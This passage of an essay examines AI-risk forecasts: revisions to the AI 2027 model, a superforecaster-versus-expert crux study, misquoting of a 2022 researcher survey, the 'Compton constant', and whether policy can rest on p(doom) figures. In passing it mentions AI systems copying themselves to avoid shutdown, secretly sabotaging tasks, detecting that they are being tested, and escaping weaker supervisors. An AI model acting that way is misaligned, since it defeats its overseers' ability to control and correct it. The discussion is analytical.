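| New values for the inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year | Slower growth in 80% horizons than expected (0.6 years), and re-estimation |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years | An assumption the modellers had overlooked, a bug, and a less optimistic method |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year | Revised projections |
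| Computing power for experiments | 1 year | A factor missing from the old model |

The overlooked assumption was that improving AI software never gets harder. Suppose a company's research effort doubles every year, and each doubling of its software's efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. Efficiency then doubles once a year. If AI now makes the researchers permanently twice as productive, the overlooked assumption implies that efficiency will double twice a year, or ten times in five years. But if the rising difficulty is included, the boost adds only one doubling in total, so efficiency doubles about six times in five years. The real model is more complicated, but it had the same fault.

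Outsiders came very close to finding the bug. After titotal showed that the research speed-up made no sense when run backwards, a reader suggested fixing this by treating progress as a constant human part plus an AI part that grows exponentially. That is in effect the formula Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to use, though nobody in the discussion seems to have realised it.

Yet the bug explains only half of one part of the two years in the table's second row. New data account for about 0.6 years. Most of the rest came from the forecasters rebuilding their model, which they say changed their views more than new evidence did. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the rebuilding the critique prompted. The modellers themselves clearly benefited from writing their assumptions down, because they could hardly have discovered a hidden assumption about software research in an intuition.

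In April 2025, Lifland used intuition to set his overall median about two years later than the model's, to allow for mistakes he didn't know about. By December he thought the later date looked more accurate.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier again, mostly for reasons other than criticism. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave METR's updated time-horizon measurements, which anyone can look up, as one reason for the April update. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, but this was a judgement, and a sceptic could have seen the same impressive new model and kept three years. If horizons double steadily every four months, a threshold one third as long arrives about six months sooner. His median moved by well over a year, so the cut could explain much of the change but probably not most of it. In August, the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates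 and somewhat more confidence, because of better modelling and evidence.

Kokotajlo had at least said in advance, in December 2025, what would change his forecast. He would move it earlier if time horizons kept growing at the same pace or faster, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. Few people with a p(doom) have published similar conditions. He also mentioned private information that pushed him towards earlier dates, but readers could not assess that information.

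### "Informed by" or derived from

The critique also started an argument on the forum LessWrong about the impression *AI 2027* had given. One reader now suspected that the forecasters had tuned the model's inputs until the output matched their intuitions. The reader still gave those intuitions some weight, because the forecasters were thoughtful and had a good record, but felt that the publicity had presented them as a different kind of evidence, a plain extrapolation of measured trends. Another participant thought nobody should have expected the dates to follow from a calculation. On this view, the team began with a broad picture of how AI might develop and used the modelling to check that the picture didn't clash with known trends.

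Lifland pointed out that the website described the forecast as a best guess "informed by" trends, war games and other sources. The first reader agreed that the wording was accurate, but thought that pointing people to long technical appendices suggested something stronger. Lifland also granted that he had probably unintentionally tuned the inputs somewhat towards his beliefs.

There is decent evidence that the model's inputs did not just restate the forecasters' beliefs, since the results surprised them. According to the AI Futures Project's record of past forecasts, Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2035 to 2032 in late 2024, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of the reasoning behind the model's "benchmarks and gaps" version. The model brought their forecasts closer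 together, though they still differed by three years in April.

The argument then turned to whether the forecast should carry a disclaimer. Lifland admitted that the write-up lacked a prominent statement of how much the forecast depended on debatable input choices, and that the same omission had annoyed him in other people's forecasts. But he hesitated to add a warning because he feared that people outside the rationalist community, which is used to such models, would conclude that the forecast was useless, when he considered it quite informative. He added that this might be motivated reasoning. The reader who had raised the issue replied that a hostile takedown could damage the forecast's credibility more than an honest warning would.

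Lifland's fear was reasonable, since some people do treat "partly a guess" as "worthless". But a forecaster could use the same argument to leave out any weakness, and then readers couldn't tell how much the forecast should change their views. A more specific warning would also be harder to misread. For instance, the write-up could have shown near the top how far its two modellers disagreed about the most important threshold, and what date each modeller's threshold implied.

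The December 2025 announcement added a warning near the beginning that only some of the model's values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, which visitors to the website can change. Several newspapers still wrote about the new model, so the admission evidently didn't make everyone dismiss it.

### Looking for a test that both sides accept

If explicit numbers expose assumptions, they should be most useful when two groups disagree and want to know why. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its project with 22 forecasters, mentioned earlier, for this situation. The sceptics, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12%, were mostly superforecasters, and the concerned group, who put it at 20%, were all specialists. They assessed possible cruxes, which were questions that would be answered by 2030. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was and how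 likely they would consider catastrophe if that answer proved correct. One of the leading candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

Neither side changed its view much during the project. The institute expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap between them by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

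That may look worse than it is because the gap is measured in percentage points. Suppose some result made the sceptics raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, while the concerned group stayed at 20%. The gap in percentage points would shrink by about 5%, but the ratio between the two estimates would fall from about 170 to about 17. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention might care a great deal about a tenfold rise.

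Since the number is small, the two groups evidently disagree about what would follow if AI became capable of evading control, as well as about whether it soon will. If they had differed mainly over whether it will, the answer in 2030 would have brought them close together. Over the next thousand years, though, their median probabilities that AI would do severe harm were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. That harm included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could do severe harm, and whether the result would be extinction or something less final.

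The project used numbers to locate the disagreement, which is part of what defenders of explicit numbers promise, but it did much less to resolve the disagreement. Conversation without numbers might have uncovered the same differences in outlook, but it would have been harder to notice that the leading cruxes had so little effect on those differences.

### Who reads the code

Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up included their ranges and medians, but titotal made several of the most damaging discoveries, such as the unused RE-Bench fit, by reading the code. A published date alone would have exposed neither the unused fit nor the bug. This suggests ranking forecasts by how much they let readers check. A bare probability gives readers almost nothing to check, a breakdown like Carlsmith's shows them which steps matter, and working code also lets them see whether the calculation matches the description.

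Few people can use a model's code, even when it is only about 300 lines long, as it is here. The *AI 2027* team said that hundreds of people had reviewed at least part of the text before publication, but the mistakes remained. One blogger who tried the simulation distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed most of the other problems. The critic titotal, who had professional experience with computer models, needed an article almost as long as the write-up to explain what was wrong. By the time the article appeared, the *AI 2027* website had had almost a million visitors.

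One good audit of a forecast can serve all its readers, just as one person can check a proof for everyone. But someone has to give up their spare time to do it, and an obscure forecast may never attract a critic that determined.

Forecasters who respond to criticism by adding detail can make their models harder to check next time. The June 2025 update added equations for research staff and accumulated research, most of them unexplained at first, and titotal decided not to examine them. The December model has 33 parameters, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an alternative with eight. It calls the larger model's detail admirable and somewhat necessary, but warns that complicated models can be harder to understand and more sensitive to their assumptions. Changing one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the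 time horizon get easier, could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

This parameter derives from the 10% figure that titotal had criticised the year before. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who asked titotal to examine the December model singled out what appears to be the same parameter. This is a clear success for defenders of explicit numbers, because critics have agreed on which assumption matters most, they know how much it matters, and anyone can change it on the website. But nobody has a good way to measure its value, and more criticism won't provide one.

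Some of the reasoning is also hidden from readers. In an explanation published by the AI Futures Project, one forecaster guesses that, apart from the explicit parameters, the biggest difference from Kokotajlo is at the level of "vibes". Kokotajlo feels that extrapolating from recent coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while the other forecaster feels that it takes longer. The same forecaster admits to not fully understanding one of Kokotajlo's arguments about how long a horizon is necessary, so readers outside the team are unlikely to understand it better.

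### What experts may lose by explaining themselves

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that transparency can damage the expertise it is supposed to check. Experts often have reasons that only people with similar training can appreciate. If they have to justify themselves to outsiders, they can invent simpler reasons, which gives the public a false account, or limit themselves to decisions that outsiders will understand, which deprives the public of some of the skill it was relying on. Nguyen doesn't conclude that experts should work in secret, because transparency also catches bias and corruption, but he thinks it does real harm even when it catches them.

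Kokotajlo's forecast from December 2025 shows how that might happen with a model. He intuitively expected full automation of coding in less than five years, but the model gave a later date. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. Four months later he was moving back towards earlier dates. He deferred because he thought the model was more likely to be right, so this is not quite the pressure that Nguyen describes. But an explicit calculation is easier to defend in public than an intuition, so a forecaster who expects criticism has a reason to prefer it.

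How much forecasters lose by explaining their forecasts in terms outsiders can follow depends on how much intuitive skill they have. Kokotajlo can point to a largely intuitive 2021 forecast of AI progress that he thinks has held up well, so his sense of the pace of progress may be worth protecting. Nobody has had similar feedback on extinction. Experts who explain a p(doom) this way probably lose less, since there is little sign that the number reflects such skill. Lifland and Kokotajlo also limit the loss by publishing a separate overall forecast beside the model's output, which can include what they know but the model leaves out. But outsiders can't examine the difference between the two very well.

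In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, objected to made-up probabilities. He accepted the laws of probability as a standard for good reasoning, but advised people not to turn a feeling into a figure, calculate with it and treat the result as their final belief or decision. He argued that people can weigh uncertain evidence without numbers, and may lose something when they translate a feeling into one. Physicists were about to start the Large Hadron Collider, and some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. Most people who gave this a chance of one in a thousand probably just meant "very unlikely", but they would be committed to expecting one destroyed planet from every thousand experiments with the same risk.

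A later commenter replied that "one in a thousand" still allows a real argument about the collider in a way that "there's a chance" does not. Someone can point out that the figure implies an absurd number of destroyed planets, and the first person can then lower it. Yudkowsky and the commenter can both be right, because Yudkowsky was mainly warning against acting on an invented number and the commenter was recommending it as something to argue about. A 10% estimate of AI risk can therefore be a good way to start a discussion even if it is a poor basis for a budget.

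### Whether no model would be better

Some formal models have done harm, or at least misled people for a long time. The 1961 edition of the economist Paul Samuelson's textbook projected that Soviet output, then around half of America's, would overtake it between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition changed the dates to 2002 and 2012. An economy half the size of its rival catches up in 23 years if it grows three percentage points faster, in 70 years if it grows one point faster, and never if it grows no faster. The dates therefore mostly reflected an assumption about Soviet growth. They made the error easy to see as the Soviet Union kept failing to catch up, but the textbook continued to forecast that it would.

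Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 paper on public debt had more immediate influence. They reported that advanced economies with debts above 90% of national income had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average, and politicians cited the paper in support of spending cuts. Three years later a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. He and two colleagues corrected the formula, made different choices about the data and the weighting, and got average growth of 2.2%. Critics could dispute the published average from the start, but they needed the spreadsheet to find the error in the formula. Anyone who wants credit for exposing their assumptions should publish the working along with the result, as Lifland and Jurkovic did.

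A user of the Effective Altruism Forum cited both cases to argue against the idea that a shoddy model is better than none. The user has a point if people would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know. In practice, people without a formal model usually rely on an informal one. A minister who says that AI won't replace researchers for decades has assumed something about how capable AI would have to become and how fast it is improving. Readers can't tell from her statement whether those assumptions are wrong by a factor of ten.

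In the critique of *AI 2027*, titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, on the grounds that precise dates would encourage overconfidence, and advised people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Yet titotal also expressed confidence that AI could not set off a runaway improvement in its own software, a strong claim about the future that matters at least as much as the shape of a growth curve. Two readers asked for the argument behind this claim, which they needed before they could begin to disagree. By contrast, readers could test Lifland's 10% within an afternoon by changing one number in the code. A third reader wanted to know what probability titotal gave to AGI by 2030, because a student deciding whether to leave university to work on AI safety needs at least a rough idea of that, however uncertain everyone is.

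## What happens to the numbers in public argument and policy

Critics such as titotal read the code behind a forecast, but most people see only the figure, often after several others have shortened the original statement. The result may be a claim that no forecaster or survey respondent made. A much-repeated example is the claim that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

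### How a survey answer became a slogan

The claim comes from a survey from the summer of 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the organisers contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and that 738 replied, some only in part.

Two of the questions could have produced the slogan. For one, respondents were to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of these respondents, 48% gave the worst outcome at least 10%. The other question, about losing control of AI, went only to a random subset. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of that subset gave 10% or more to extinction or similar disempowerment. No question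 covered extinction alone, so the survey can't show how many researchers gave extinction itself a 10% chance.

The slogan spread in the spring of 2023. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin opened a New York Times essay with it, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023). A month later the physicist Max Tegmark repeated it in Time, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* covered a presentation by Harris and Raskin. A later version appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

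| Version | Claim | Lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" gave at least 10% to extinction or similar disempowerment | The failure of control; a subset's answers became everyone's |
| Tegmark | Half of AI researchers, further down "half of all AI researchers", gave at least 10% to extinction | Disempowerment; the 83% of invited researchers who didn't reply |
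| BroBible's headline | Half of AI researchers believe AI could cause extinction | The 10% |
| If Anyone Builds It | 48% of 738 conference attendees gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome | The assumption that machines will outperform people; authors became attendees |

The survey's own team was the first to shorten the result. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* summed up the answers about extinction or disempowerment as "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%". Katja Grace has since acknowledged in AI Impacts' FAQ that "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had other catastrophes in mind. She sees some evidence that they did, because several mentioned other dangers in written comments.

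Later retellings aren't always less accurate. The version in *If Anyone Builds It* is the most recent in the table and the most accurate. BroBible's headline understates one of the results. Only a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero, so if the headline's "could" means any chance at all, about three quarters thought AI could turn out that badly.

All four versions leave out the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome, which was 10%, twice the median for an extremely bad one. A campaigner for faster development could announce just as accurately that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of being extremely good for humanity. On average, respondents gave 50% to the two good outcomes together and 31% to the two bad ones.

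The survey is still useful in public debate. AI Impacts argues that people often used to assume nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and that this would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. The survey refutes that assumption, and even the sloppier versions of the slogan are accurate enough to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* when they call such surveys "misinformative" and tell policymakers to ignore them, because policymakers have good reason to want to know how common a worry is among the people who build a technology.

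But some people used the slogan to argue for more than that. Harari and colleagues asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Tegmark imagined half of all astronomers giving an asteroid the same chance of wiping out humanity. Both comparisons make the survey answers look better supported than they are, because aircraft engineers can base their estimates on test results and astronomers can base theirs on orbital data.

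An engineer's hunch would still keep most people off the plane, because missing a flight does little harm. The comparison therefore depends on how much harm waiting would do, as well as on the 10%. Harari and colleagues mention cures for cancer and solutions to the climate crisis, but argue that no amount of benefit matters "if the foundation collapses". By their own figure, though, there is up to a 90% chance that it doesn't collapse, in which case the benefits would matter a great deal.

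Gizmodo misreported the next survey in a similar way, describing the 2023 results as a finding that "there's a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% came from the general question about AI advances, not the one about losing control. More importantly, Gizmodo presented the typical respondent's belief as a fact about the world, although it did quote the researchers' warning that such forecasts are not a reliable guide to the truth.

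Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, came to regret taking part in the survey. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions never specified how extinction would happen, and that such vague ideas distract from urgent problems. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers worry about extinction. Both points seem right to me, because a question that specifies no mechanism can measure worry, but legislators can't use the answers to decide what to regulate.

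### From fears to numbers and back

Narayanan and Kapoor describe how experts translate vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then translate back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who said as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission that she was a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. When Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10%, newspapers treated it as a shocking admission.

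Khan may have meant that she was optimistic compared with the people around her, some of whom perhaps said 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that 15% is about a thousand times what they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. That puts their threshold for optimism, though not their estimate of the risk, at about 0.015%, or roughly 1 in 6,700. This is a demanding standard, since even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 25 times too high. The numbers were useful here because without them, people probably wouldn't have noticed how differently Khan and her critics understood the word "optimist".

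Replacing a number with words can also weaken the claim. On 9 September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave Hubinger's figure as over 10%. The same day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within the decade, a phrase that would also cover a chance of one in a billion.

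Much of the public discussion was about Hubinger's motives. People called his post a communications blunder or clever marketing for Anthropic, which was weeks away from going public. Axios answered by showing that other prominent people had said similar things, including Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%), Elon Musk (up to 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (25%). This fairly answers the charge that Hubinger invented the figure for the occasion. But Amodei was talking about things going very badly, which need not mean extinction. And If Anyone Builds It quotes Hinton in 2024 as saying that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. An editor can therefore quote Hinton correctly and present him as either roughly agreeing with Hubinger or far more worried.

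The way a forecast defines its terms can matter even when the forecast is well supported. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agree with the 96%, because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in three subjects. But they think this definition is too weak for the forecast to be much use to a government. A headline that quoted only the question's title would suggest a far more dramatic development than the one being forecast.

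Some people who are most afraid of AI dislike these numbers too. If Anyone Builds It complains that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures "like baseball cards", as though discussing a science-fiction story. It also objects that a single figure hides what a person thinks society will do. Suppose two people both say 70%. One believes nobody can prevent the disaster, and the other believes governments could prevent it but won't. If everyone mistakes the second view for the first, they may give up on a danger they could have averted.

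The same page nevertheless collects about a dozen such statements and advises readers to treat them as experts "reporting that we're facing a genuine emergency", even if the figures are far from reality. Narayanan and Kapoor describe policymakers using the numbers in much the same way. Neither argument depends on whether an estimate is 5% or 20%, but Narayanan and Kapoor want experts to drop the numbers and say plainly what they fear, while If Anyone Builds It keeps them mainly because they convey fear.

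### The Compton constant

Tegmark wants to make the numbers more rigorous. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that in May 2025 he urged AI companies to copy the safety calculations physicists made before the first nuclear test in 1945, which some of them had feared might ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark said his own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

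Tegmark calls the quantity the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua describes it as the probability that an all-powerful AI will escape human control. In the paper behind the proposal, Tegmark and three of his students study how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

The precedent rests on a figure that seems to be misquoted. dev.ua repeats The Guardian's statement that the 1945 test went ahead because Compton had calculated the probability of disaster as slightly less than one in three million. The figure probably comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about *three in one million*, and the calculation came out slightly lower. That is nine times as high as one in three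 million, so somebody seems to have inverted the fraction. The interview also presents three in one million as the highest risk Compton would accept, and he was recalling it 14 years after the test.

In a 1946 report, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller instead compared the energy that nuclear reactions in the air could release with the energy that the hot air would radiate away. They found that the losses were always greater. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later insisted that igniting the atmosphere was impossible and that probabilities had nothing to do with it. Konopinski and his colleagues were a little more cautious, and recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

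The physicists could reassure people because they had a theory of how fast burning air gains and loses heat, but AI companies have no comparable theory of when a system escapes control. Each company computing a Compton constant today would have to choose its own model of what an escape involves, so one might report 0.1% and another 30%. Computing the constant could still be worthwhile if the companies published their reasoning. Requiring them to publish only the constant would mostly produce more figures like Hubinger's, issued under company names.

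### Persuading people with words

The best-known warning about AI contains no number. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other researchers signed it. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but call it "admirably blunt".

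Leaving out numbers made the statement easier to sign, because the signatories would probably not have agreed on a percentage. If Anyone Builds It quotes signatories including Bengio, who said in 2023 that he had arrived at about 20%, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, who gave more than 80%. Another signatory, Paul Christiano, gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in that time. Jan Leike would say only that his p(doom) was between 10% and 90%.

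The statement relied on the reputations of the people who signed it. According to Porter, experts rely on this kind of authority when outsiders still trust them. The wording commits the signatories to a claim that critics can question, that AI belongs beside nuclear war. But it doesn't show that some of them thought disaster unlikely and others thought it almost certain, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone deciding what the priority should involve.

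AI developers also use words when they want to reassure people. In 2026, developers rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers didn't intend) as "low" or "very low" in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and dangers. Without a definition, such ratings are hard to refute. Suppose testers discover that a model secretly sabotages one task in a thousand. Readers could disagree about whether this is compatible with "very low" risk, because the phrase specifies no threshold.

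Verbal risk estimates are also hard to combine. If "very low" means a 1% chance of disaster per model, and companies release twenty such models with independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. If it means 0.01%, the chance is about 0.2%. A government that reads "very low" in twenty system cards can't tell which of these risks it faces.

Some institutions define their probability words with numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, and "unlikely" for up to 33%. Readers can check what such a phrase means, but the scale would suit extinction poorly, since a 9% chance of everyone dying would count as "very unlikely". US aviation regulators require a failure that would bring down an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers can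 work to that standard because they have long records of how often parts fail.

A verbal rating can be easier to challenge than a number if it comes with evidence. A system card usually describes the tests behind the rating, so an outside researcher can argue that the tests were too easy or that the model had detected that it was being tested. Hubinger's "above 10%" sounds more exact than "very low" but comes with no comparable evidence to examine. Developers could improve their ratings by saying in advance which test results would change "very low" to "low".

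Official rules have mostly accepted risk estimates expressed in words. Companies can sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models promise to estimate the probability and severity of harm from several dangers, including loss of human control. They can express the estimate as a probability, a score, or a word such as "moderate". They must also decide beforehand what level of risk they will accept, defined largely by what a model can do.

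California's 2025 law on the most advanced models specifies the severity of harm in numbers but describes its likelihood with adjectives. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This is probably sensible for now, since investigators can count deaths and damage afterwards, but nobody can yet measure the probability of losing control. But it means a company and a regulator could disagree about whether a risk is "material" without either being clearly wrong.

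### Whether governments may act on such figures

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using p(doom) in policy is partly moral. They hold that a law needs a justification that published odds for a horse race don't, because people can ignore the odds but have to obey the law. Their example is a law restricting open models, which companies release for others to download and modify. It would burden some people and companies heavily and others hardly at all. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A minister would therefore have to justify the probability behind the law, and the forecasters she would have to rely on can't give her a good justification.

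This is a strong argument against a law that rests on a number alone. But a legislature can justify a restriction without any p(doom). It could point to the agents that attacked Hugging Face and explain why more capable ones might do worse. Voters can examine that reasoning and reject it. People an AI system might kill also have a claim to an explanation, since they never agreed to the risk. If companies may go ahead until someone proves how large the danger is, the burden of proof falls on the potential victims.

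Narayanan and Kapoor, who place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, say that low estimates of AI risk would deserve the same scrutiny as high ones if anyone used them to justify restrictive policies. They present this as a strange future possibility, but a national law that stopped local governments from regulating AI, on the grounds that the danger was negligible, would arguably be an example.

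They also worry about what happens if officials take the numbers seriously and calculate with them. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, a safety programme is worth its cost $C$ if

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability of catastrophe without the programme, $r$ the share of that risk it removes, and $L$ the value of what the catastrophe would destroy. Suppose a programme costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk. Counting eight billion lives at $1 million each, much less than US regulators use, makes $L$ equal to $8,000 trillion. The programme then breaks even when $p$ is 0.125%. At 1% it yields benefits of $8 trillion, and at 0.01% only $80 billion. Both probabilities sound tiny, but the first justifies the programme eight times over and the second makes it a waste of money.

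The share $r$ matters just as much, but people seldom publish an estimate of it. If the programme removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would break even at a p(doom) of 12.5%, which is above Hubinger's minimum. And if a policy increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, a higher p(doom) would be a reason to oppose it. So a government couldn't decide whether to restrict AI from p(doom) alone, even if the estimate were accurate.

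$L$ can include everyone who might ever live, and some people consider that loss so vast that almost any probability above zero would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minuscule chance of eternal reward outweighs everything they might give up on earth. They are right to distrust this reasoning, which also makes careful forecasting pointless because the conclusion would be the same at 10% and at one in a billion.

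The case for drastic action doesn't depend on counting future people. A 5% risk that AI kills everyone is an expected loss of 400 million people alive today. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a risk of 5% is more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk would have drastic implications, possibly including a halt to AI development, but they conclude that it would be "incredibly unwise" to make such decisions on so little evidence.

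Doing nothing is also a decision on the same evidence. A government that turns down the trillion-dollar programme is acting as if $p$ were below 0.125%, or as if the programme worked less well than its supporters claim, even if no minister has thought of a number. AI Impacts argues that policy decisions are "big bets on guesses about the future", and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It suggests treating the figures as a reason for urgent and more careful analysis, but does not recommend acting on their exact values.

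Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader of their essay replied that the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The original test is biased towards low estimates. When the risk is close to zero, reducing it brings almost no benefit, so any policy with no other benefit fails the test, however cheap it is.

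Some policies, such as better protection against hackers, are worth having even if an AI catastrophe is unlikely, so governments can adopt them without settling the argument about p(doom). To approve or reject a policy whose other benefits don't justify its cost, officials have to judge roughly how likely the catastrophe is and how much the policy would help.
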